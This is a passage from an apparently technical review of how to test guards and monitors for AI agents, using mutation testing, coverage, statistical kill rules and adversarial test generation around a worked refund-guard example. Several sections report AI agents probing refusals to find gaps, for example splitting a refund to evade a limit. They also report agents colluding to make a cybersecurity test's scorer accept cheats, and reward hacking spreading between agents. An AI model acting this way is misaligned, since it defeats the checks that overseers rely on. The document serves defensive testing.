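Just and colleagues and Papadakis and colleagues disagree partly because they designed their studies differently. Just and colleagues compared a test set with the same set plus the test that exposes a fault, while Papadakis and colleagues compared random test sets at fixed sizes. Chen and colleagues give good reasons to discount the low correlations from the second design, but their criticism doesn't prove that a high mutation score is sufficient for finding real faults. Just and colleagues found that more than a quarter of the faults they studied were not coupled to any common mutant.

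A team with one guard and one set of tests wants to know which test to write next. The most relevant findings are that coverage helps choose tests until there is no more coverage to gain, that mutants help after that, and that surviving mutants at Google pointed to tests that would later have been needed. None of the studies provides a formula for converting a score into a number of undiscovered faults.

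### From Java libraries to guards

How far these findings apply to guard code depends first on which faults the studies used. Just and colleagues started from 1,179 revisions that developers had marked as bug fixes and kept the 357 faults that they could reproduce with a test and separate from other changes, so their set includes only faults that somebody had noticed. People rarely complain when a guard allows too much, so a collection of repaired guard faults would contain too few false allows. Tests could do well on that collection and still miss the errors that matter most.

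Errors also stay hidden more easily in a guard because it has few possible verdicts. A test that runs a faulty line is therefore probably less likely to catch the fault in a guard than in these libraries, though no study described here measured this on guards.

Coverage also stops being informative after very few tests when a guard is small. The refund guard reaches that point with four tests, which kill only one of four mutants. Inozemtseva and Holmes note that their random test sets rarely had very high coverage, so their results describe lower coverage levels than a well-tested guard has.

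Even judgements about which test gaps matter can be wrong for guards. Niedermayr and colleagues deleted the bodies of methods in 14 Java projects to find methods that tests executed without detecting the deletion. They then rated how serious each gap was, and rated methods that validate input "low" because such methods don't significantly influence what the program does. That is reasonable for many libraries, but a guard does little except validate input.

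Their rule for yes-or-no methods would also be too lenient. They made one version of each method that always answers "yes" and one that always answers "no", and counted the method as tested if the tests caught either version. Test 1, which checks that a refund of 50 to Ana goes through, catches a refund guard that always denies. The guard would therefore count as tested even if no test caught a version that allows everything. A team should require its tests to catch both versions.

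There is less evidence from higher-stakes code. In *Comparing Mutation Coverage Against Branch Coverage in an Industrial Setting*, Parsai and Demeyer (2021) found that mutation analysis of a medical imaging component revealed weaknesses in its tests that branch coverage had missed. They did not compare either measure with real faults. Garg and colleagues showed that some mutants behave like known vulnerabilities, but not that programs with higher mutation scores have fewer vulnerabilities.

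There is even less evidence on guard code itself. The closest case is Hill's verifier, which wrongly accepted a bundle despite a perfect score. One case isn't enough to tell whether guards with high scores have fewer false allows on average. Ravi and Coblenz used planted faults to measure the strength of property-based tests, so their comparison depends on the same assumption about mutants. To test the assumption on guards, someone would have to record the scores of many guards on a fixed date and count the false allows that people later find, with every guard searched equally thoroughly.

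In the meantime, a team can apply the Google design to its own repair history. For each repaired fault, it restores the guard and the tests as they were before the repair and runs the mutation analysis. It then checks whether the tests added with the repair kill any of the surviving mutants. If the team has kept some faults back for a final check, it should do that check first, because this analysis reveals them. The result will be rough, because even if eight of ten past faults had such a mutant, the long-run share could lie anywhere between 44% and 97%. The team should look more closely at the faults without one, since each shows either an operator to add or a kind of omission that only the list of refusals can catch.

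## Measuring tests when the agent or the guard is a language model

The refund guard returns the same decision for the same call every time, so a test either always fails on a given mutant or never does. With a live agent, the result can change from run to run, because the agent may propose a forbidden refund in one run and decline the request in the next. A team still needs some tests with a live agent. Calling the guard directly is the best way to test its rules, but it can't show whether the agent's calls reach the guard or whether the payment program follows the guard's decision.

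### Deciding when a mutant is killed

Suppose a developer deletes the customer check. In one test, Ana asks the agent to refund Ben's order, and the agent proposes the refund in 30% of runs. With the check gone, the shop pays Ben in all of those runs. If the team runs the test three times and counts the mutant as killed when most runs pay Ben, the chance of a kill is

3 × 0.3² × 0.7 + 0.3³ = 0.216.

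If a single payment is enough, the chance is

1 − 0.7³ = 0.657.

More runs widen the gap. With five runs, the majority rule kills the mutant 16% of the time and the single-payment rule kills it 83% of the time. With nine runs, the single-payment rule kills it more than 95% of the time.

A single forbidden action should be enough to show that the guard has failed. The intact guard never pays Ben, whatever the agent proposes, so a payment to him can't be a false alarm.

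The majority rule makes more sense when a test checks for any change in the agent's behaviour, such as a different order of tool calls. Suppose an unchanged agent departs from its usual order in 10% of runs. With three runs, the single-occurrence rule would "kill" an exact copy of that agent 27% of the time, and the majority rule about 3% of the time. A team can measure this error by including a few unmodified copies among the mutants.

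*AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) proposes a more general statistical rule based on a 95% confidence interval, a range of plausible values for the true pass rate. A test passes if the whole interval is at or above a required rate, fails if the whole interval is below it, and is otherwise inconclusive. If the required rate is 85% and 45 of 50 runs succeed, the interval is about 79% to 96%, so the result is inconclusive. At the same 90% success rate, 100 runs are still too few for a pass, and 200 are just enough.

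Under Bhardwaj's definition, a test kills a mutant if the test's verdict changes, if the pass rate changes by a significant and large enough amount, or if the distribution of outputs or steps shifts. The first condition is too loose. With 200 runs, an agent that succeeds 90% of the time is right on the borderline for passing, so two batches of runs of an unchanged agent would get different verdicts about half the time, and an exact copy would then count as killed. The definition also lets test results decide which mutants are equivalent, which inflates the score.

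Sequential testing, which Bhardwaj adapts from the statistician Abraham Wald, is more useful. The tester reassesses the evidence after every run and stops once it is strong enough to decide either way. With a 5% chance of a false alarm and a 10% chance of a miss, telling a 90% pass rate from an 80% one takes about 100 runs if the tester fixes the number beforehand, and about 54 on average with a sequential test.

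*AgentAssay* also reports that comparing agents' behaviour had 86% power to detect changes, while pass/fail tests had none. Every pass rate in that experiment stayed at 100%, so the result doesn't show that pass/fail tests miss failures. Experiments with planted regressions were still in preparation.

### Faults planted in ten agent workflows

Kahani and Bagherzadeh (2026), in *Mutation Testing for Multi-Agent Workflows*, planted faults in the same ten systems whose forbidden agent–tool pairs they had counted in their coverage study. They changed the specification that says which agents exist, which tools each may use and which agents may hand a conversation to which others. Their 14 operators fall into four families:

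| What changes | Operators |
|---|---|
| Hand-offs between agents | Remove, redirect, reverse or add one |
| Tools | Remove a permission, point it at another tool, rename a tool, make a tool fail |
| Restrictions | Permit a forbidden pair, forbid a permitted pair, delete a restriction |
| Agents | Remove one, swap two agents' instructions, clear an agent's instructions |

The small airline service from the coverage study yields 35 mutants. In one, the triage agent can no longer hand conversations to the agent that answers questions, so customers with questions are stranded. In another, the question-answering agent is allowed to change customers' seats. Most ordinary requests still work in both.

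The operators produced 1,873 mutants across the ten systems, and Kahani and Bagherzadeh ran a sample of 1,084. They ran each test three times on the original and three times on the mutant, with GPT-4.1 mini in every role, for a total of 29,601 agent runs. They used three criteria for a kill:

- Structural: the set of tools used, blocked calls or hand-offs changed.
- Outcome: the agent refused a task it had previously completed (or the reverse), or the order of its steps changed.
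- Safety: the agent successfully made a call that the original specification forbids.

All three criteria required a majority of the three runs.

The study compared four sets of tests. The first imitates a developer's quick checks and covers everything within two hand-offs of the agent that receives requests. The second is a random tenth of all possible tests. The third imitates a benchmark of task success. For each agent, it has one test that reaches the agent and one in which the agent uses a permitted tool. The fourth is the reference set, which contains every test, including a probe for each forbidden pair of agent and tool.

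| Test set | Structural (983 mutants) | Outcome (1,010 mutants) | Safety (177 mutants) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's quick checks | 0.717 | 0.725 | 0.559 |
| Random tenth | 0.488 | 0.506 | 0.401 |
| Task success | 0.560 | 0.563 | 0.503 |
| Reference | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The best ordinary set therefore missed more than a quarter of the structural mutants and 44% of those that led to a forbidden call.

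The reference set's scores are perfect by construction, because a mutant was counted in the denominator only if at least one test aimed at the changed element killed it, and the reference set contains all of those tests. This matters most for safety, where the operator that permits a forbidden pair produced 126 mutants but only 116 counted. The other ten also permit a forbidden call, but the agents didn't make that call often enough for the mutants to count. With those ten included, the reference set would score 116 ÷ 126, or 0.92, on this operator.

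The kill rule affects the safety scores too. A forbidden call that succeeded in one run out of three did not count as a kill, although it would be a failure on a real system. The paper also defines the denominator inconsistently, by a majority of runs in one place and by any single run in another.

Kahani and Bagherzadeh selected the three ordinary test sets by simple rules, as stand-ins for tests written by developers. The sets' scores show what such selections would miss in these ten systems with one fairly weak model. Developers' own tests could do better or worse.

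The ordinary sets scored only 0.19 to 0.28 on mutants with a deleted restriction, but these low scores don't measure permitted violations. In Kahani and Bagherzadeh's set-up, an agent also needs a positive permission to call a tool, and deleting the restriction doesn't add one. The agent still can't call the tool, so the deletion doesn't give it abilities it seldom uses, as Kahani and Bagherzadeh suggest. None of these mutants counted under the safety criterion. Better evidence comes from the operator that turns a forbidden pair into a permitted one, on which the ordinary sets scored between 0.49 and 0.62 under the outcome criterion.

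### Making the agent attempt the forbidden action

Tests of ordinary tasks rarely give an agent a reason to use a permission it shouldn't have. If the agent proposes a refund to Ben in 5% of runs, three runs expose the deleted customer check only 14% of the time. If the customer in the test insists on Ben's refund, and the agent then proposes it in 60% of runs, three runs expose the missing check 94% of the time. Each row in the list of refusals therefore needs a scenario that pushes the agent toward the forbidden action.

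The test also has to record whether the agent proposed the action, because a run without a proposal provides no evidence about the guard. Suppose 100 runs produce no false allow, but the agent proposed the forbidden refund in only ten of them. The 3/*n* bound on the guard's failure rate then has to use *n* = 10, not 100. Agents may also behave better when they recognise a test, which is another reason to count proposals rather than runs.

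Some scenarios will never lead the model to propose the call. In those cases, the team can replace the model with a stand-in that always proposes it.

### How a large test set hides a local fault

Teams often summarise tests of agents as a single pass rate. *Generated Evaluation Suites as Diversity-Driven Search for Real Agent Regressions* (Yadav, 2026) shows that this rate can reveal little about a fault that affects only a few tests. A language model read the policy and tool descriptions of a simulated airline's customer-service agent and wrote 90 scenarios, three for each of 30 requirements. Yadav then changed the agent's configuration in seven ways, such as removing a tool or cutting off most of the policy. Yadav counted a fault as detected if the pass rate fell by more than 10 percentage points and the drop was statistically significant.

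The 90 generated scenarios detected one of the seven faults, and 50 hand-written tasks detected none. Much of this outcome was predictable from a simple formula:

largest possible drop = tests that the fault can affect and that passed before ÷ all tests.

For example, one fault removed the tool for cancelling reservations. Seven of the 50 hand-written tasks needed that tool, and three of those had passed before the change. The fault could therefore lower the pass rate by at most 6 percentage points, which is below the threshold. All three tasks failed, but the number of tasks passed rose from 25 to 27 because chance improvements in unrelated tasks outweighed the failures. On a second set of tasks, for an online shop, removing a tool broke all six tasks it could break, and the pass rate also rose.

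Among just the seven tasks that needed the cancellation tool, Yadav found a statistically significant drop of 43 points. Three more runs of each task confirmed the breakage but not its size. The faulty agent failed all 21 runs, and the original passed only 3, all on one task, so two of its three passes in the first run were probably luck.

Deleting a rule can improve the results. The airline's agent had been applying a 24-hour cancellation rule too strictly, and without the rule it scored 31 points higher on the 13 hand-written tasks that involved it. None of the generated scenarios involved that rule, so deleting it could not lower the agent's score on them.

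The one detected fault made the agent transfer every customer to a human. It affected conversations of all kinds, so the overall pass rate was the right measure for detecting it. Checks that compared only the final state of the database revealed the fault less clearly, because an agent that does nothing passes any test in which the database should stay unchanged. Having a language model read the conversations revealed it much more clearly.

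This is a small study with one example of each fault, and Yadav chose the narrower scores after seeing the main results. But the formula doesn't depend on those results, and it applies directly to a guard. If 4 of the shop's 200 agent scenarios ask for a refund to the wrong customer, deleting the customer check can lower the pass rate by at most 2 points. Adding 200 scenarios that don't test this check reduces that maximum to 1 point. The shop should therefore report a result for each row in its list of refusals, and treat any false allow as a failed test whatever the overall pass rate.

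### Coverage of a guard that is a model

Some guards are language models themselves, such as the classifiers in Claude Code and Codex. The shop could replace its three checks with a model that reads the policy:

```python
def model_guard(call, conversation):
    answer = ask_model(POLICY, call, conversation)
    if answer == "allow":
        return "allow"
    return "deny"
```

Two tests, one for each answer, reach 100% line and branch coverage. If one of them tries an unexpected answer, they also show that the function denies the call when the model returns one. They give almost no evidence of whether the model judges refunds correctly, because that judgement depends on the model's billions of parameters, not on these four lines.

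Researchers once hoped to measure coverage inside the model instead. A neural network consists of many small units called neurons, each of which computes a number from the outputs of others. *DeepXplore* (2017) introduced the measure

neuron coverage = neurons that at least one test activates ÷ all neurons,

where a neuron counts as activated if its output exceeds a chosen threshold. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) describes it as the counterpart of statement coverage. It promised to show which parts of a network the tests had left unused, even when they had run every line of the surrounding program. In *DeepXplore*, 10,000 test images of handwritten digits activated between 57.7% and 83.6% of the neurons in three networks.

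A later, finer measure divides the range of outputs that each neuron produced during training into sections. *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) gives the definition of this measure and several others. *Revisiting Deep Neural Network Test Coverage from the Test Effectiveness Perspective* (2020) describes another finer measure, modelled on MC/DC and based on whether a change of sign in one neuron changes the sign of a neuron in the next layer.

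Critics say that activating more neurons doesn't reliably go with the qualities testers care about. *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) states this in its title, where robustness means that a network keeps giving the right answer when its input changes slightly. *Towards Understanding Deep Learning Model in Image Recognition via Coverage Test* (2025) still motivates the measure by comparison with ordinary code, where covering more statements makes tests more likely to find a problem.

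The comparison between activating a neuron and running a line of code is weak. A programmer writes a line such as `if customer != session_customer` for one purpose, and a test that never runs the line leaves that purpose untested. A neuron usually contributes to many judgements at once, so activating it doesn't test any particular rule. A team that uses a company's model over the internet also generally can't see the neurons.

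### Labelled cases and altered inputs

A team can measure how often the model gives the right answer. The team writes labelled cases, each a proposed call with the verdict the policy requires, and counts false allows and false blocks separately. It can create more cases by altering these, for example by changing the customer or rewording Ana's request.

In *Breaking Models to Test the Judge*, Delcourt, Ben Chaaben and colleagues (2026) tried the method on language models that check diagrams of software designs against written descriptions. They made 547 altered diagrams with 11 operators, each of which added, removed or reversed one element, and gave each diagram to three models with each of two prompts. The models detected the planted defect in 82.4% of the 3,282 judgements.

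Detection rates varied widely around the average, depending on the type of error. The models detected 97.8% of attributes that came from an unrelated subject, but only 62.3% of missing attributes and 72.6% of missing classes. The same models would have scored much better on a set of cases with many obvious errors. For a guard, the obvious cases might be refunds of a million, and the equivalent of missing attributes might be refunds without the required confirmation.

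A judge can also score well by complaining about everything. GPT-5-mini detected 86.6% of the defects, about as many as GPT-5.3-Codex, which detected 87.1%. But on unaltered diagrams, people judged only 35.5% of GPT-5-mini's complaints to be valid, compared with 63.7% of GPT-5.3-Codex's. A model guard that blocks nearly every call would have the same flaw, so tests need permitted cases as well as altered ones.

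Delcourt and colleagues also compared wording to decide automatically whether a complaint referred to the planted defect. In the sample they used to set up this comparison, about one match in seven was wrong. A guard's verdict is easier to score because it is one word, but a test that checks the model's reason has the same matching problem. Even the people who judged the complaints agreed on only 65% of them at first. If two people can't agree from the shop's policy whether a refund is permitted, someone has to clarify the policy before the case can measure the guard.

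### False allows that the task result hides

In *PolicyGuard*, Kang, Yu and Hwang (2026) tested a guard of this kind on the airline tasks that Yadav used. The guard is a language model that reads the whole conversation, the policy and a checklist before any call that would change a booking. It then allows the call, or blocks it and advises the agent on what to do next. Kang and colleagues found 43 requirements in the policy, 29 of which depend on the conversation or on information the agent looked up earlier, such as whether the customer confirmed the booking.

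A guard that sees only the call can't check those requirements, because the same call may be right after one conversation and wrong after another. When Kang and colleagues hid the conversation from a version of their guard, the agent's success rate on tasks that required a change to a booking fell from 26% to zero. This suggests a useful kind of altered input that keeps the call the same and changes only the history. For the shop, a test could propose a refund of 60 to Ana once in a new session and once after an earlier refund of 60, and a guard that gives both calls the same verdict must be wrong about one of them.

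Kang and colleagues counted how many calls the guard blocked in tasks where the agent should have refused the customer's request. The same model served as agent and guard in each row:

| Model | Calls blocked | Share | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14 of 14 | 100% | 79% to 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3 of 4 | 75% | 30% to 95% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 18 of 19 | 95% | 75% to 99% |

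The intervals are wide because the agents declined most of these requests themselves, which left few for the guard to block. Even if a guard misses nothing, it takes 60 cases to bring the 3/*n* upper bound on its miss rate down to 5%.

Running the same cases repeatedly does not replace adding new ones. Ten runs of each of 20 cases produce 200 verdicts, but if the model misunderstands one kind of refund, it will probably get all ten runs of that case wrong. The confidence interval should therefore be based on a sample of 20 cases, not 200 verdicts. Repeated runs still help find cases where the model's verdict varies.

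The two calls that the guard wrongly allowed show why a team has to record the guard's verdicts, not just task results. The guard accepted the agent's false claim that a gift card covered the price difference on a new flight in one call, and its false claim that a certain flight existed in the other. The airline's booking system rejected both calls and the bookings didn't change, so the benchmark scored the two tasks as successes in all four trials. Judged by task results, the guard scored 24 of 24 for each of the three models on the tasks that required a refusal, despite these two errors.

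The labels are approximate because Kang and colleagues gave each call the label of its task instead of judging it separately. A call in a task that required a booking change counted as permitted, even if the agent made it before the customer had confirmed. By this count, the guard blocked 95 of 233 permitted calls with GPT-5.4, but some of those blocks were correct, while others were clearly wrong. For example, one version of the guard rejected a customer's plain confirmation because it wasn't the single word "yes". The agent completed that task in all four trials without the guard but in only one with the guard. A team that wants a reliable false-block rate has to label individual calls.

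### Mutating the instructions of a model guard

A model guard's rules are in its instructions, and a team can mutate those as it would mutate a policy. For example, it can delete the sentence about refunding only the customer in the session, rerun the labelled cases, and check whether they reveal the deletion. The single-occurrence rule doesn't work here, because the original guard may also miss a case now and then.

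Suppose the shop has 20 cases of refunds to the wrong customer. The original guard misses one, and the mutant misses the same one and seven more. If the deletion had no effect, any case whose verdict changed would be equally likely to get worse or better. The chance that all seven got worse would then be

0.5⁷ ≈ 0.008,

so the cases have killed the mutant. If only three cases had changed, all for the worse, the chance would be 0.5³, or 0.125, and the result would be inconclusive. At least five cases have to get worse, and none better, to bring it below 5%. A row with fewer than five cases can't kill a mutant by this rule, even if the mutant gets all of them wrong.

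A mutant can also survive because the instructions repeat a rule. Kang and colleagues found that the checklist in their guard's prompt omitted the policy's rule against changing cabin class after a passenger has flown part of the trip. The guard also receives the full policy, so it may enforce the rule anyway. If a team deletes one copy of a rule that appears twice and no verdict changes, it should delete the other copy too before concluding that the cases are too weak. It should also rerun the cases whenever the provider updates the model, since an update can change the guard's verdicts even when the shop's code and instructions stay the same.

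## Allowing for an agent that looks for gaps

An agent can read a refusal and try something else, whereas a generator picks each input without regard to how the guard responded to the last one. A failure rate measured on generated inputs therefore doesn't show how often the guard will fail against an agent. If Ana asks for 180 and the guard refuses, even an agent trying to help her may pay her 90 twice.

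### Average and worst-case detection

Suppose a guard wrongly allows one in 1,000 of the forbidden calls that a generator produces. Then 5,000 independent tries meet the gap at least once with probability

1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.993.

An agent that learns from refusals needs fewer tries to find a gap. Suppose the forbidden calls come in 1,000 equally likely kinds and the guard lets one kind through. An agent that chooses each try independently will repeat many kinds the guard has already refused. An agent that never repeats a refused kind finds the gap within 1,000 tries, and in about 500 on average. If each refusal let it rule out half of the remaining kinds, ten tries would be enough. Stating the reason for a refusal makes tests more precise, but it also gives the agent more to learn from. One compromise is to write the full reason to a log that only the testers can read and give the agent a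 shorter reason.

Average detection weights each kind of forbidden call by how often it occurs in the test. Worst-case detection is the detection rate for the kind that the guard catches least often. In this example the average is 99.9% and the worst case is zero, so once the agent has found the gap, every further call of that kind goes through.

The UK AI Security Institute studied this problem for monitors, which are models that review an agent's actions and flag harmful ones. Its paper *Attack policy selection can make monitor evaluations misleading* (2026) found that the same monitor missed between 0.2% and 23% of successful attacks, depending on how the testers generated them.

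*The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) found that stronger attacks, adapted to each defence, got past published defences for language models. METR and Redwood Research investigated the July 2026 incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reports that they found agents had discovered a general way to cheat on a cybersecurity test within four hours, then worked together for days to make its scorer accept the cheats.

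No test tries every call, so nobody can measure the worst case directly. Most of the methods below search for bad cases instead, and the true worst case may be worse than any they find.

### Mutants written with the tests in view

Ordinary mutation tools plant faults without using the tests. *Beyond Rule-Based Mutation Testing* (Kiele, Saad and colleagues, 2026) gave language models a short programming problem, its correct solution and its tests, and asked them to add a subtle bug that those tests would miss. The problems came from two Python collections, HumanEval (164 problems, averaging 7.7 tests each) and MBPP (378 problems with 3 tests each). A much larger hidden set of tests was used to check whether mutants that passed the visible tests were really faulty.

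The table shows the share of mutants that passed the visible tests but failed a hidden one. The model is Gemini 3.1 Pro, which did best of the five models on both collections.

| Source of the mutants | HumanEval | MBPP |
|---|---|---|
| mutmut, a rule-based tool | 4.4% | 5.7% |
| Model that had not seen the tests | 12.2% | 23.0% |
| Model that had seen the tests | 87.8% | 79.1% |

On HumanEval, the visible tests killed 143 of the 164 mutants (87%) that the model wrote without seeing them, but 4 of the 164 it wrote after reading them. A good mutation score can therefore be almost useless for predicting whether tests will catch faults that someone has chosen to fit their gaps.

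The visible tests were few, and Kiele and colleagues did not vary their quality, so a thorough test set might hold up much better. The result also depends on the model. The weakest of the five, GPT-4.1 Mini, scored 31.7% on HumanEval with the tests in view. A team testing its own guard also has no hidden tests to show which surviving mutants are real faults. Even the hidden tests in this study had gaps, and 65 of the best model's mutants passed them. One of the researchers reviewed these by hand and found that 49 were genuine faults, 9 were equivalent to the original and 7 depended on something unclear in the problem statement.

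Suppose the shop has repaired the refund guard by adding a session total. The variable `paid` starts each session at 0, and the function now ends like this:

```python
    if paid + amount > LIMIT:
        return "deny"
    paid = paid + amount
    return "allow"
```

A model that had read the tests might change the third line to `paid = amount`. The guard would then store only the latest refund. It would still deny the second of two refunds of 60, so the test of the session total would pass, as would the other five tests. But it would allow any number of refunds of 50. The stateful property test would probably kill this mutant quickly, because about one in six random sequences of three refunds between 1 and 100 takes the mutant over the limit.

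Such mutants are most relevant when a coding agent maintains the guard and can read the guard's tests. They don't measure how well the guard handles an agent that chooses its calls. Like other mutants, they can't represent a missing check.

### Meeting the letter of a requirement

*Bounded Loops* studies gates, which are programs that decide whether an agent has finished a task properly. Its method needs no access to the checking code. Five agents each saw a task's instructions, its description and finished work that the gate had accepted. They had to edit the work so that it still met the letter of the requirement but defeated its intent.

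The agents wrote 38 edits for ten tasks and exposed 16 defects in the gates. Some edits kept a required heading in a contract but negated the obligation beneath it. Four of the defects were in a gate that checks whether every module of a program has a test. The paper's mechanical operators could not exercise that gate, because they change one file at a time and the requirement concerns two. The agents' claims also need checking. One agent changed an invoice quantity from 50 to 50.0 and reported a fault, but the two numbers are equal, so the gate was right to accept the edit.

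After repairs, the gates rejected all 38 edits and all 171 damaged files that the mechanical operators had produced. Those 171 rejections put the 95% upper bound on the rate of wrong acceptances at 2.2%. The researchers then froze the gates and tried new operators that kept a document's structure but removed its content. The gates wrongly accepted 14 of the 60 resulting files, or 23.3%. The earlier lack of errors showed that the old operators could expose no more faults, and the upper bound applied only to the kind of damage they caused.

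To use this method on the refund guard, a tester would show an agent the shop's policy and a permitted session, hide the guard, and ask for refunds that obey the policy's wording but defeat its purpose. The policy limits the total in one session, so the agent might pay Ana 100, close the session, open a new one and pay her another 100. The guard would be right to allow this, because the policy as written permits it. The shop would then have to decide whether it meant the limit to apply per session or per customer. Testing with mutants of the guard would not reveal this problem with the policy.

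The method can miss checks that rely on an answer from the thing they are checking. Two outside agents that audited the paper's software found three such checks. Neither the mechanical operators nor the edits could reveal them, because both changed only the work being checked and not the machinery that reads it. The refund guard would have the same fault if the agent supplied the value of `session_customer`, since it could then make the two names match. All the guard's tests would still pass, because the tests supply both names. To find this fault, someone has to trace where each input comes from in the real system.

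### Strengthening properties with wrong programs

A property can be true and still accept wrong programs. For a sorting function, a property that requires the output to be in order accepts a program that ignores its input and returns 0, 1, 2 and so on. A property that requires the output to have the same elements as the input accepts a program that reverses the list.

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Superficial Tests*, built PROBE to address this weakness. One model writes a property-based test, and another tries to write an incorrect program that passes it. If the second model succeeds, PROBE uses that program as an example of what the property must exclude and writes a stricter test. PROBE stops when an incorrect program fails the test or after a set number of rounds.

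On 82 Python functions with 695 mutants, PROBE's tests killed 78.0% of the mutants, compared with 68.2% for tests that the same model wrote directly. PROBE cost nearly three times as much. Without the adversarial step, its score fell by 7.5 to 11.6 percentage points, depending on the model. Li and colleagues also submitted 56 bug reports to the developers of widely used Python libraries, who confirmed 45 of them.

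The mutants came from mutmut, so the scores don't show how well PROBE's properties would catch faults written to evade them. The 82 functions were also the only ones of 256 for which every tool compared had produced a test that passed on the correct code. PROBE also depends on clear documentation. In a manual review of 20 of its tests, the one invalid test came from a description that used "less than" in a specialised mathematical sense. Li and colleagues describe telling a real violation from intended behaviour as an open problem.

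The original refund guard is a wrong program of the kind PROBE looks for. It satisfies the property "the guard denies every refund above 100", so a stricter property about the session total is needed. A second wrong program might round each refund down to a whole number before adding it to the total. This program would pass the stateful test, which draws only whole amounts, even though refunds of 0.99 would never increase the total. If the payment program accepts fractional amounts, the generator has to produce them too.

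### Search guided by refusals

A test can also imitate an agent's persistence by using each verdict to choose the next call. Suppose a tester wants to know whether the original guard will allow Ana more than 100 in refunds in one session. A generator that draws whole amounts uniformly from 1 to 10,000 gets a refund allowed in 1% of its calls. It needs an average of 2.7 allowed refunds to exceed 100 in total, or about 270 calls. A search that starts at 180, halves the amount after a refusal and repeats it after an approval needs only three calls. The guard denies 180, then allows 90 twice.

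A further experiment by Kiele and colleagues gives some idea of how much feedback helps. They told the model why its mutant had failed and allowed up to two more attempts. For mutants written without sight of the tests, Gemini 3.1 Pro's success rate on HumanEval rose from 12.2% to 83.5%. With the tests in view, it rose from 87.8% to 98.2%. This feedback was much more detailed than a bare "deny", though. They gave the model the input that had exposed the mutant and the expected output, and told it when a mutant had passed even the hidden tests. An agent that learns only that the guard refused its call would probably improve less.

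A search also needs a measure of progress. For the session total, that can be the amount paid so far. The customer check has no such measure, because a refund to Ben is either refused or not. A tester who can read the guard's log could score a call by how many checks it passes before a refusal, much as PROGRESS scores inputs by the preconditions they meet. If the search finds nothing, that shows only that this search, with this score and this number of calls, found no gap. It doesn't give a failure rate.

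Retries matter for a model guard even if the agent learns nothing from them. *Bounded Loops* points out that if a check wrongly accepts a fraction α of attempts, independently each time, the chance of at least one wrong acceptance in *m* attempts is

1 − (1 − α)ᵐ.

With α at 1%, the chance that the guard wrongly allows at least one of ten attempts is 9.6%. The formula underestimates this chance if the agent's later attempts are better than its first. The paper proposes measuring whether α rises over successive attempts but has too little data to do so. A shop with a model guard could measure this by counting false allows separately for first, second and later attempts.

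The paper also proves that if an action needs the approval of both a coded rule and a model, adding the model can increase false blocks but not false allows, however easily an agent persuades the model. The coded limit on the session total would therefore still hold if Ana's agent persuaded a model guard to approve the second refund.

### Estimating the risk left after testing

Even when testing has revealed no failure, the results contain some information about what remains undiscovered. Marcel Böhme and colleagues have applied methods from ecology to this problem, treating program behaviours like species that a survey may have missed. The simplest estimate, named after I. J. Good and Alan Turing, is

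chance that the next input shows new behaviour ≈ behaviours that occurred exactly once ÷ inputs tried.

Suppose 10,000 random calls produce 40 different behaviours, such as distinct paths through a guard, and three of these occur only once. The estimated chance that the next call produces a new behaviour is 3 ÷ 10,000, or 0.03%. If every failure would count as a new behaviour, the chance that the next call reveals the first failure is at most the true chance of a new behaviour.

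This estimate assumes that the next input comes from the same source as the earlier ones. An agent that adapts breaks this assumption because it chooses its next call based on what the guard has already done. The estimate can then be badly wrong. If a tester sends the original refund guard 10,000 random calls, each in a new session, every one of its four `return` lines will probably run many times. No behaviour will then have occurred exactly once, so the estimated chance of finding a new one will be zero. Yet an agent can get past the policy at its first attempt by paying Ana 90 twice.

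The estimate is still useful for deciding when a particular generator has stopped being productive.

### When one model writes the guard and its tests

A model that misreads a policy when writing a guard may misread it the same way when writing the tests. If it takes the shop's limit on total refunds per session to be a limit on each refund, it can write a guard that doesn't track the total and tests that never propose a second refund. Every test then passes, and the mutation score can be perfect.

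*TestSuiteBench* (Egashira, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) measured how well coding agents write tests from a specification, without seeing any code. The researchers prepared detailed specifications for 165 command-line programs and, for each program, an average of 74 mutants that each broke one requirement. The agents wrote a complete set of tests from each specification and, in separate runs, wrote the program itself.

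| Model | Mutants its tests killed | Its tests that were valid | Reference tests its program passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 55.5% | 96.1% | 91.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 50.1% | 94.3% | 92.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 37.7% | 94.4% | 86.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 19.3% | 74.1% | 65.4% |

The better models evidently understood the descriptions, since their programs passed around nine in ten of the reference tests. Yet their own tests missed between 45% and 62% of the faults. Access to the working program raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score only from 37.7% to 38.1%. The tests often omitted combinations of inputs. For example, one description said a command accepts several file paths, but Sol tested it with a single path and missed a mutant that ignored the second. A refund guard test that makes only one refund per session has the same weakness.

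When all the mutants are pooled, the tests from Opus, Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash together killed 59% of them, compared with 54% for Opus's tests alone. If the three models' misses had been unrelated, the combined figure would have been about 82%. The gap doesn't prove that the models shared misunderstandings, because some mutants are harder to kill than others. Egashira and colleagues did not run a model's tests on the program that the same model had written, so their study doesn't measure how often the two contain the same error.

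*Bounded Loops* cites more direct evidence from related work. When one copy of a model handed its work to another, both failed on 90% of the missions on which either failed. Using a different model reduced this overlap, but changing only the vendor did not. However, both copies were doing the work, rather than one writing checks for the other.

The paper proposes an experiment that a team could adapt for a guard. One model writes faulty versions of the guard, and the team runs them against that model's own tests and against tests written by another model. If noticeably more of the faults get past the model's own tests, the team has a good reason to use separate authors.

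Whichever model writes the tests should work from the policy rather than from the code. The replication with language models found that tests written from faulty code tend to confirm the fault. The policy also needs enough detail. On 30 programs, replacing the detailed descriptions with the developers' own documentation cut Sol's mutation score from 25.5% to 4.0%. A list with one row per refusal gives the model much more detail than a paragraph of policy.

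Cheating can also spread between agents that read each other's work. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents on programming problems that included a faulty test. Agents could pass this test only by cheating, which the instructions forbade. In the first experiment, 7% of agents working alone cheated, compared with 94% of agents that had seen a teammate's cheat marked as accepted.

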